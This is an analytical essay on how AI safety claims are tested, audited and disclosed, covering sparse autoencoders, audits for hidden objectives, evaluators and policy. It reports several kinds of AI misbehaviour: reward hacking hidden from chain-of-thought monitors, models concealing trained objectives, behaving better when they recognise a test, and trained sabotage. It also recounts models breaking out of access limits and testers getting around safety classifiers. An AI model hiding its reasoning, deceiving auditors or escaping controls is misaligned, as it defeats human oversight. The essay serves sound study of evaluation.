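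Tests also tend to leave out certain users. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test general-purpose systems as if every user were a typical adult. In one example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester would probably have dismissed this as silly, but a child might have obeyed. The paper's evidence is a collection of incidents, some only alleged, so it can't show what share of harm better tests would have prevented.

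A test that asks each question only once can miss failures that appear with repeated use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) runs the same 90 prompts 100 times on each model, because a language model can refuse a dangerous request one day and grant it the next. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in their expected number of failures in use. Over a million requests, a failure rate of 0.01% means 100 failures and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000, but a test of 300 prompts would probably find none in either model.

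Some evidence suggests that forecasts can stay accurate outside the tested conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe a forecasting method called ADeLe, which rates the demands that a question makes on 18 abilities and predicts whether a given model will answer correctly. Across 15 models, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates was 0.011 on familiar kinds of task and 0.022 on new kinds. The error doubled but stayed small, which is encouraging for predicting ordinary accuracy. Rare harms are harder to predict, since a forecasting error of two percentage points is 20 times a failure rate of 0.1%.

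### The case for narrow tests

No test can cover every use of a general-purpose model, because it has millions of users and nobody can list all the ways they will use it. But developers can describe what they left out. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it reported that two Claude models had not spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't conclude that the models never would attempt sabotage.

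Once somebody notices a neglected condition, developers can also cover it with few tests. In the coding example, about 75 tests on unusual file systems would have had a 95% chance of revealing a 4% failure rate. Another ordinary test, after the first 3,000, would have added almost nothing. A buyer who rewards the total number of tests encourages the developer to run more ordinary ones, which are usually easier to write.

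Narrow tests are also cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare because every model answers the same questions under the same conditions. This makes them useful for tracking progress on a particular task, but the model that scores best may not be the safest in use. Suppose model A fails on 0.1% of ordinary jobs and 4% of unusual ones, while model B fails on 0.2% and 0.5%. A scores better on a test of only ordinary jobs, but if 5% of jobs in use are unusual, A fails on 0.295% of all jobs and B on 0.215%.

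The best reply is that staged release supplies the wider evidence, because the developer gives the system to a few customers first and watches what happens before expanding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that AI control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident response. In the coding example, 10,000 jobs in the first stage would produce 20 or more failures, so the developer would soon learn that the 0.1% limit didn't hold.

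Staged release is less likely to catch rare disasters. A failure that happens once in a million jobs has only a 1% chance of appearing in the first 10,000. The first customers may also be unusual. If they are mostly software companies that keep good backups, for instance, the first stage also covers too few conditions.

### Hidden tests, outside testers and tracking after release

Hidden tests are the best protection against leakage and against training a model to pass, but they don't necessarily cover more conditions. A secret set of 3,000 ordinary coding jobs would miss the unusual file systems just as a public set would. Hidden tests also stop being secret once an evaluator runs them through the developer's own service, which exposes the questions to the developer.

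Outsiders who choose the test conditions can include ones the developer would rather avoid, as European regulators did when they tested cars on the road. Their main disadvantage is that they lack the developer's records of how people use the product, so they may spend months on situations that rarely arise. The developer could give the tester a random sample of real requests, stripped of personal details, and the tester could add rare but dangerous cases that the sample would probably miss.

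Tracking after release is the only one of the three that observes real use, including conditions nobody thought to test. But it finds problems only after customers have encountered them, and only if somebody notices. If customers report only one deletion in ten, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% will appear to have a rate of 0.02%, below the limit from its laboratory tests. A developer that makes failures hard to report would look even safer, so anyone who rewards a low incident rate also needs to check how the developer finds incidents.

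Such tracking is still uncommon. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and just 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they were using for accuracy, changes in behaviour and misuse. They also cite research that found only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. If such plans are rare even in medicine, where regulators already expect evidence of safety, buyers of ordinary business software will seldom have records to check a developer's test results against.

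## Interpretability claims as evidence of safety

A developer can't test every situation its customers will meet, but it can try to explain why its model behaves well. If a chatbot refuses to help with weapons because it recognises dangerous requests in general, it should also refuse those that nobody tested. A good explanation could reassure buyers about far more cases than a test could. Tomei and colleagues include interpretability among the areas where they want disclosure, and a convincing explanation might also earn a developer cheaper insurance. But some popular interpretability methods produce equally convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

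### What an explanation has to get right

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone grow a dangerous virus. Its developer could highlight the words in the request that most affected the answer, such as "virus". The developer could also report which features were active inside the model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent a concept, such as biological weapons. Or the developer could quote the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote before answering.

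Any such explanation has to be faithful, meaning it describes what produced the refusal. Researchers can check this by changing the supposed cause. If they switch off the "biological weapons" feature and the chatbot still refuses, something else was responsible. The explanation also has to be reasonably complete. The feature might work as described while another part of the model makes the chatbot obey anyone who claims to be a doctor. Finally, the explanation has to hold under new conditions, such as when the request is in Swahili or after the developer has trained the model further.

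Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it often doesn't accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues which found that models often used hints they were given without saying so in their reasoning. Research on "fairwashing" has also shown that a company can deliberately present a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model, so outsiders shouldn't rely on an explanation just because it sounds reasonable.

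### Maps that ignored the model

An explanation map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Researchers used to judge these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a harder test. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises one should change a great deal.

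Maps from two of the methods changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and has no connection to the classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and someone looking at them could easily have thought that the network had learned to recognise it.

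*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. So a method that fails in one setting may work in another. But it is hard to tell which settings a method works in, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary picture.

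### Features in random networks

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to describe a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one point, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Nearly all the z's are zero at any moment. Another language model then usually describes each feature, based on passages that activate it. The description scores highly if it helps predict which other passages will activate the feature.

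Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of them with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell to about chance.

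A random network has learned nothing about law, but it still passes on information about the words it receives. One of its features might respond only to the word "court", and the description "the word court" would perfectly predict when that feature responds. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks responded mostly to one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you would expect of more abstract concepts. The autoencoders therefore found something that came from training, but the usual score didn't measure it.

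In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are already known. They invented 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and combined about 20 at a time to make artificial activity. All four autoencoder designs reproduced this activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation. But three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A model's most dangerous behaviour may well be rare, so a list of features could look thorough but omit the ones behind that behaviour.

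They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each one random or nearly random. These autoencoders scored almost as well as unrestricted ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions that predict the feature | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

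The partly random autoencoders could still learn a fair amount, however. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical. That leaves room for a component of 0.6 in some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, but it does show that a developer's reported score of 0.90 is very little evidence until readers know that a partly random autoencoder gets 0.87.

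Averages over features can mislead too. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features. Of these, 9,900 have clear descriptions, but each is active on only one word in 10,000. The other 100 make no sense, and each is active on half of all words. The developer can truthfully say that 99% of the features are interpretable, yet a typical word activates about 50 unexplained features and only one explained feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends weighting each feature by how often it is active, which would expose this problem.

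### Comparison with simpler methods

In March 2025, the same team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) described testing whether autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which adds up the model's internal numbers using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreak prompts.

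The team measured each method by the chance that it would score a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. For the linear probe, this chance was over 99.9%, even on the new requests. Single features did worse. Combinations of about 20 features could match the probe on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite, because they expected a few meaningful features to be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data. They decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

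The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking for question marks. The team fixed the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could catch such flaws about as well.

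In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that the negative results mostly concern known concepts. Training a probe for harmful intent requires examples of it, so you can't train one for a danger nobody has thought of. Autoencoders may be more useful for finding such dangers. The best way to test that is to hide something in a model and see whether people can find it.

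### The blind audit

Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, and Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human ratings of their answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a chatbot on documents describing all 52, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, along with new ones it read about later. It had evidently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

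The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, didn't. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and tricking the model into revealing information. The fastest team used an autoencoder to find features active on the incriminating documents.

This is impressive because nobody told the teams what to look for. But the successful teams had both the internals and the data, so the comparison can't show which kind of access mattered. Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler text search could have replaced the fastest team's use of the autoencoder, though they also found other uses of autoencoders that worked better than the search. The documents stated the supposed mistakes openly, which may have made the objective unusually easy to find. A real model might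 acquire a bad objective from millions of examples, none of which mentions it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test larger and repeatable in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly arguing against AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

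With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to over 50%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity had mixed results overall but helped a lot in some cases. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent's success rate rose from 0% with conversation alone to 88% with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Autoencoders helped less, though in one investigation they listed features such as "AI governance and oversight", which gave the agent topics to ask about.

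These success rates matter whenever a developer says its audit found nothing. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem, and an audit finds it 50% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden problem is still 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. If the audit finds the problem 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. An investor who doesn't know the success rate can't tell which figure to use.

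Anthropic has also used interpretability methods on models it was about to release. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. This result, which made Anthropic's own product look worse, is better evidence than a list of features because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

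In 2026, Anthropic tested its audits by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models did this when used inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who imitated only ordinary customers could easily have missed the sabotage. Anthropic didn't train the models to evade the audits, though, so the test doesn't measure how well the audits would catch a model that tries to evade them.

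### A penalty on honest reasoning

In October 2026, Google described what happened when one of its training runs accidentally penalised written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. A coding model might make a broken program pass its tests without repairing it. Developers can penalise these shortcuts, but in this run the model could also lose points for writing about a shortcut in its reasoning.

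*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Someone who judged only by the wording, the easiest measure to read, would have expected about 39 at the end and thought the model had improved a lot. But the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many.

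In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other runs.

The model could reduce its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and the second was evidently easier. Investors who pay more for models with reassuring reasoning would put similar pressure on developers, even if nobody intended any deception. A developer that tried ten training methods and kept the one that produced the cleanest reasoning might be choosing the model that disclosed least.

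Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. In simple experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model's answers for mentioning a kind of cheating also removed those mentions from its unpenalised reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

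Written reasoning is still valuable. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers reported that they read a leading model's reasoning and caught it reward hacking. Internal signals could provide a second check. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a signal inside models accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. Such probes might catch shortcuts that the model doesn't write about. But if developers trained models to avoid triggering the probes, they might repeat Google's accident with a different signal.

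### Should tests count for more than explanations?

Konrad and colleagues argue that permission to use an AI system should depend on checks of how it performs in a specific use, with explanations as only one part of the evidence. Hospitals similarly rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence, without asking for a theory of how a surgeon's brain works.

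They also point out that a model can represent a danger internally without acting on it. In one medical study they cite, by Basu and colleagues, the gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal activity and the model's output was 53 percentage points. With a gap that size, a developer could truthfully say that its model's internal activity registers 95% of dangerous drug combinations even if the model warns patients about only 42%.

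Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements in place of explanation. A system should have a defined area of use, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing it. They argue that a system lacking any of these shouldn't be approved for high-stakes areas. The list is sensible, but each item gets only a yes or a no. A monitoring plan that catches one failure in ten could still get a yes, much as ESG raters gave companies credit for having a policy.

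The main objection to relying on tests is that they miss rare failures, such as misbehaviour that appears only when a user mentions a particular employer. Models can also behave well because they recognise a test, and Konrad and colleagues accept that this weakens test results.

Explanations can help with both problems because evaluators can use them to decide where to look. In the AuditBench investigation that found features about AI regulation, the agent used those features to choose its next questions, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion. An alarming explanation is useful even when the method is unreliable, because evaluators can test whether the danger is real. A reassuring explanation is harder to use this way. If an autoencoder recovers less than a tenth of a model's features, finding no dangerous ones is only weak evidence that the model has none.

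### What a checkable claim would state

The claim "We can see that our model recognises dangerous requests" is too vague to be proved wrong. A developer could instead state how often its method misses dangerous requests and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose a probe catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, the probe will catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged request in 100 will be dangerous. The 90% and 1% figures sound excellent, but a buyer also needs to know what share of flagged requests are dangerous to judge whether its staff could handle the alarms.

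The claim should also state its coverage, such as the model version, languages and kinds of request the developer examined. For a set of features, it should give the share of the model's activity that they explain, weighted by how often each feature is active. That share isn't enough on its own, since the autoencoders that missed over 90% of the invented features still explained 71% of the variation.

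Readers also need a baseline. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same method on a random network, and the Google DeepMind results show why the comparison should include a simple probe. For a detector of dangerous requests, a list of forbidden words would be another useful baseline. If the list catches 88% with the same number of false alarms, the probe's 90% is only a small improvement.

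An evaluator could also estimate an audit's error rate by hiding a known problem in each of 20 copies of a model and counting how many the auditors find. If they find 15, the success rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. The planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so the success rate on natural problems could be lower.

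Before anyone tests an interpretability claim, the developer should make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. It might predict that switching off a feature will cut refusals of dangerous requests from 95% to below 20%, or that its probe will catch at least 435 of 500 dangerous requests that an outside evaluator has kept secret. A probe with a true success rate of 90% would miss that target only about 1% of the time, while one with a true rate of 80% would almost never reach it.

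## What AI companies disclose and what outside evaluators may publish

AI developers publish a lot about their own models, but outsiders can rarely check it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Within weeks, companies and evaluators were arguing about what the evaluators could publish.

### Reports, frameworks and laws

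A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer built it and how it did in tests. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its safeguards. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Some publish risk reports on how much danger their current models pose.

These documents leave a lot to the developer's discretion. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original 2019 model card template covers ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments. A developer can therefore fill in the template without reporting any safety tests or risk assessments. The safety frameworks are just as flexible about outside checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's framework promises external evaluations "as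 appropriate" and OpenAI's promises them "when available and feasible".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally, and send the state a summary every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to write a report on each model, including how they have used it to develop or oversee other models, and to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly third-party audit of whether the developer complies with the law, which a developer with an undemanding framework could presumably pass.

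Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose. Developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research, where a misaligned or compromised model could put flaws into code or corrupt its successor's training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers how long models work without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.

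The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how much developers disclose now. It mentions some voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders can learn from that figure how useful the model is, but little about what happens when it goes wrong. Companies have the most reason to withhold the facts that would most worry a regulator, and the paper concedes that reporting only summaries won't fully remove their fear of looking bad.

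### A falling transparency score

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. They asked each company for a report on its practices and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, half its score. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

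Part of the fall reflects a harder test. The researchers added new indicators and raised the bar for several others, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the earlier rise also came from a change of method. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports to the index, and on average they published it for 16.6 indicators. If each of those earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, the same as in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

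The index measures disclosure, and only some of that disclosure concerns safety. Ten of the 100 indicators cover a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. Others cover matters such as the water used in training or the company's organisation chart. A developer earns the point for risk tests by running them and publishing the results, whether those results are alarming or reassuring. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's, and an investor who read it that way would repeat the mistake of the ESG funds.

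The scores are better evidence on whether markets reward openness. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which is consistent with what Tomei and colleagues hope, that corporate buyers will reward disclosure. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the most secretive areas.

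They also found that companies usually publish test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A buyer therefore can't tell how far memorised answers have raised a model's scores.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that combines published test results from several sources and shows how complete the reporting is. By design, the system does not rate whether a score is good enough for safe use, since that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. Results missing from its sources are also missing from its cards. The system measures what developers report, as does the survey of open-weight models by Chae and colleagues, which found that many safety sections describe no testing.

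### What happens after a bad finding

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, comes closer to measuring safety because it tracks whether anyone fixed known problems. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of the findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks.

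Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access. They found none in 154 cases, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

This still partly measures disclosure, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw counts the same as one that ignored it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57% of the findings instead of 14%. Some evaluations do lead to fixes. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' conversations. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and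 the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

If buyers and insurers gave companies much credit for fixing problems that outsiders find, companies would have a reason to advertise the fixes. The low rate of documented responses suggests that the credit is small, or that companies think admitting the flaw would hurt them more than the credit would help.

### Outsiders inside the companies

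Most outside evaluators had tested models remotely, through the same kind of interface that customers use, and couldn't see how a company monitored the models working on its own systems. But in March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

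In July, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR and the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

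In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded" evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft broadly supported the idea. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

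The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions for making it credible. Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed fuller terms. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would see it first and could remove information that met a narrow definition of sensitive, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether the cuts affected the report's conclusions.

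On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their laboratories could take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether laboratory staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

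Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property. For example, a report that a monitoring system misses some kind of attack is hard to assess without knowing how the system works, which the company may regard as secret. Experts were also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations, which gives them another reason to care about what evaluators report.

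*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods and what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

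OpenAI's stated practice is close to what Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, while Anthropic's terms for new firms give readers less protection. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, half of them alarming, and developers use a right of approval to block 30 of the alarming ones. Readers see 70 reports, 29% of them alarming, and may not know about the other 30. If developers can only remove details, and evaluators flag the important cuts, readers see all 100 reports and know which ones to distrust.

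Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is plausible, since an inexperienced evaluator may misunderstand what it sees. But because firms gain the freedom to publish by working with Anthropic, the policy also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. An evaluator that can't work at two laboratories at once also has fewer other clients to rely on and can't compare the two laboratories directly.

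### The White House Accord

During these talks, six companies promised the US government that they would hire outside auditors. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

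The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also listed self-policing among the accord's terms. The government has not been very open about its own rules either. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with this secrecy.

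*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On December 3 it met the six companies and set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

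The companies will choose their own auditors and hire them a month before the companies' internal standards are due in January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the January deadline covers only internal standards.

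The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls were working. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December White House statement in which the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed without finding its models safe. A buyer who hears only that a developer has an auditor won't know which of the two jobs the auditor has done.

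### The case for well-designed access

Supporters of auditing think its details can be corrected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) aims for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors, and argue that AI developers could host them too.

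Outside evaluators would start with three things that are hard to examine from outside: how a company monitors its internal agents, what limits it puts on those agents, and whether its models are aligned. They would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would work continuously, because a report on a company's monitoring system may be out of date within months. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and then report on its progress.

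The events of 2026 partly support them. METR found real vulnerabilities during its three weeks at Anthropic, which a checklist of policies would not have done. But that visit and the six-day visit to OpenAI were both far more limited than the paper recommends. The OpenAI visit took place after the damage, and the evaluators lacked access to the model they were investigating.

The proposal for published responses addresses the gap the Belfer Center found. (Stephen Casper worked on both papers.) Suppose an evaluator makes 20 recommendations and the company must say what it did about each. A year later, readers could see that it had adopted 12, rejected 3 with reasons and done nothing about 5. They still wouldn't know whether the 12 changes had made an accident less likely, but they would know more than they do about most of the 179 findings in the Belfer study.

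Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest ways to protect trade secrets, such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a rival. These restrictions seem reasonable for stopping leaks, but each gives the company more influence over the evaluator. The company should therefore probably not have an observer present when evaluators interview its staff about safety problems.

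### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to celebrating the companies' offers in its title, and discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. The distinction mattered in the OpenAI investigation, where the evaluators had access to the building and some of the records, but not to the evidence that could have settled some of their questions.

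Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

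Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

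METR's report on the Hugging Face incident attempted this. It included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

This approach makes the right to publish more important. A financial auditor can examine confidential accounts and publish a short opinion, because people broadly agree on what accurate accounts look like. There is no similar agreement about AI, so readers of a short opinion have to trust the evaluator's judgement. The evidence they would need to judge for themselves is more likely to contain trade secrets. Cotra sees a benefit when competitors learn from one another's safety methods, but the companies are negotiating to prevent some of that learning.

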